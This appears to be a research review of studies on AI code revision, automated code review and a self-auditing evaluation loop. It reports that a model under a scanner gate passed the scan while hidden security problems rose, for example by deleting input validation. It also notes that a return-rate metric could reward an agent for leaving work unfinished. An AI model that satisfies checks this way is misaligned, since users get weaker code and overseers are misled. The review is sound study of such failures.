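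Studies of code security do measure harm. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten pieces of code that static analysis and expert review had found free of vulnerabilities. The model revised each piece ten times under each of four instructions, and nobody checked the code between rounds. Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to improve the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38.

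The security request is the only one of the four that resembles critique, and it did the least damage. That damage is hard to weigh against any benefit, because the code started with no known vulnerabilities and the first revision could only add them. The experiment also didn't include programmers making the same changes for comparison, and new features can introduce vulnerabilities whoever writes them.

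*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a control group. GPT-5-Nano revised 24 small programs for ten rounds, either with no safeguard or with one of several safeguards. A scanner gate rejected any revision that added a warning from a security scanner, and a test gate rejected any that failed the program's tests. Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in the revisions, then looked for security problems that the scanner could miss. The table shows the share of runs that ended with more problems than they started with.

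| Safeguard | More serious scanner warnings | More hidden security problems | Lines changed across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner gate | 0.0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner and test gates | 0.0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

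The scanner gate scored perfectly on its own measure while hidden problems became more common. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The scanner had no rule against this, so it missed the error.

Chen, Bian and colleagues conclude that the gate made hidden damage worse, perhaps because the model attempted larger rewrites once a scan had passed. Their figures give little support to that explanation, since the model changed almost the same number of lines with and without the gate. The increase may also be chance. The percentages fit 96 runs per method, which would mean hidden damage in 20 runs with the gate and 12 without it, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Using both gates together brought the rate back to 12.5%, which is hard to explain if gates do harm. The safer conclusion is that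 the scanner gate didn't reduce hidden damage, and Self-Refine made no clear difference either way.

The improvement with the full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method is too large to be due to chance. The method identifies security-critical parts of the code in advance and rejects revisions that remove them. It rejected 39% of proposed changes and completed only 77% of requested ones, so some of the benefit may come from making fewer changes.

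### Automated code review in real projects

Field data on code review cover far more cases, but they usually record whether developers accepted a comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments that AI reviewers left on 341 Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

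A developer can close a discussion without changing anything, so a resolved comment may not mean a repaired fault. Unresolved comments can also be useful. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In another 112 the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the AI was wrong.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) uses artificial histories of small programs to show how misleading such a measure could be. One rule treated a concern as resolved once the line under the comment had changed. Of the cases where the fault remained, it wrongly counted nearly three quarters as resolved. Faults can also come back. For example, a repair might make a program reject zero, as it should, but a later edit to a helper function might make it accept zero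 again. A system that stopped checking after its first success missed every such return, while one that checked again whenever relevant code changed caught about 80%. Because the histories are artificial, they don't show how common either problem is in real projects.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. They counted suggested code as adopted only if the final code moved closer to it and the project kept the change. By that measure, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. People attached code to far fewer of their comments than AI reviewers did, so the gap may partly reflect what each commented on.

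Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% the suggested code was wrong, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, so the comment may still have helped. Adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines to a file, compared with 0.09 for human ones, and slightly increased the code's complexity, whereas human suggestions reduced it. These increases aren't evidence of harm, because adding a missing safety check also makes code longer and more complex.

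Neither field study counts the defects that review removed or introduced, and neither compares similar projects with and without an AI reviewer. Field evidence is therefore thin for both net harm and net benefit. The studies also provide little data on AI agents as recipients of review. An AI reviewed AI-written code in only 928 of Zhong and colleagues' conversations, and in 94% of those the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

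### Counting fixes and broken programs

Controlled tests can provide the missing counts, but for simpler tasks. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. One of the two models then reviewed each draft without running it and returned either the same program or a new one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
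|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse overall. Claude's lower failure rate explains only a small part of the difference. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, the pass rate would have fallen by about 1 point. It fell by 8.6 points because GPT-5.5 also fixed a smaller share of Claude's wrong drafts and broke a larger share of the right ones. In one case, it discarded a working solution and wrote a different one that failed.

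Some of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from formatting. One fix only removed surrounding marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program, and Xiang and colleagues don't say how many other fixes were like this. They also didn't test a second attempt from scratch, so the gain may not all be due to review.

In a small experiment on real bug reports and feature requests, review by newer models did not change whether any patch passed. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's patches for 12 issues from five software projects. Of the 40 runs that finished, four produced patches that passed the hidden tests both before and after review, and 36 produced patches that failed both times. For nine of the issues, the models saw only the issue's title, so the reviewer may not have known what the patch had to do. Only four patches passed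 before review, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a reviewer that breaks working patches.

### An evaluation loop that corrected itself

A critic's rules can also be wrong, and running a loop for long enough may reveal the errors. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) studied their team's Chinese-language business-analysis assistant, SharpInsight, using records of 8,537 exchanges with 1,136 users. Claude Opus 5.5 answered narrow yes-or-no questions about a sample of conversations, fixed rules turned the answers into results, and a second model repeated the judgments as a check. An automated audit then looked for faults in the evaluation itself, and people reviewed its results.

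The audit led to seven corrections. The most serious problem was that, to save money, the system had shown the evaluator only the beginning and end of each long report, typically about 6% of the text. When the evaluator read 20 reports in full, their average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share in which it found no contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. Like the critics that were never shown the user's instructions, this evaluator had lacked material it needed to judge the work.

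Another rule searched for the Chinese word for "human", but 87% of its matches were the term for "artificial intelligence", which contains the same characters. In a third error, the system counted a user's return within a week as a good sign. Users returned more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), often to repeat the same request, so an agent trained to raise the return rate might have learned to leave work unfinished. The difference disappeared when Ren and Ahn excluded repeated requests, but the new definition removes the kind of return that failure causes.

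The corrections made the two models agree more often about how conversations had gone. That makes the evaluation more consistent, but both models could share a mistake, and the study has no human judgments to check them against. The study also can't show whether the loop improves the assistant, because none of the three proposed fixes had been deployed.

A gate is meant to compare the new version with the old one before any fix is released. Ren and Ahn tested the gate by repeatedly splitting users of the same assistant into two random groups. A simple statistical test raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because it treated each user's many exchanges as independent. A corrected test did so in 4.5%. At current traffic, the corrected gate has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3.6% to 6.8%, so it could easily miss a fix that did less harm than that.
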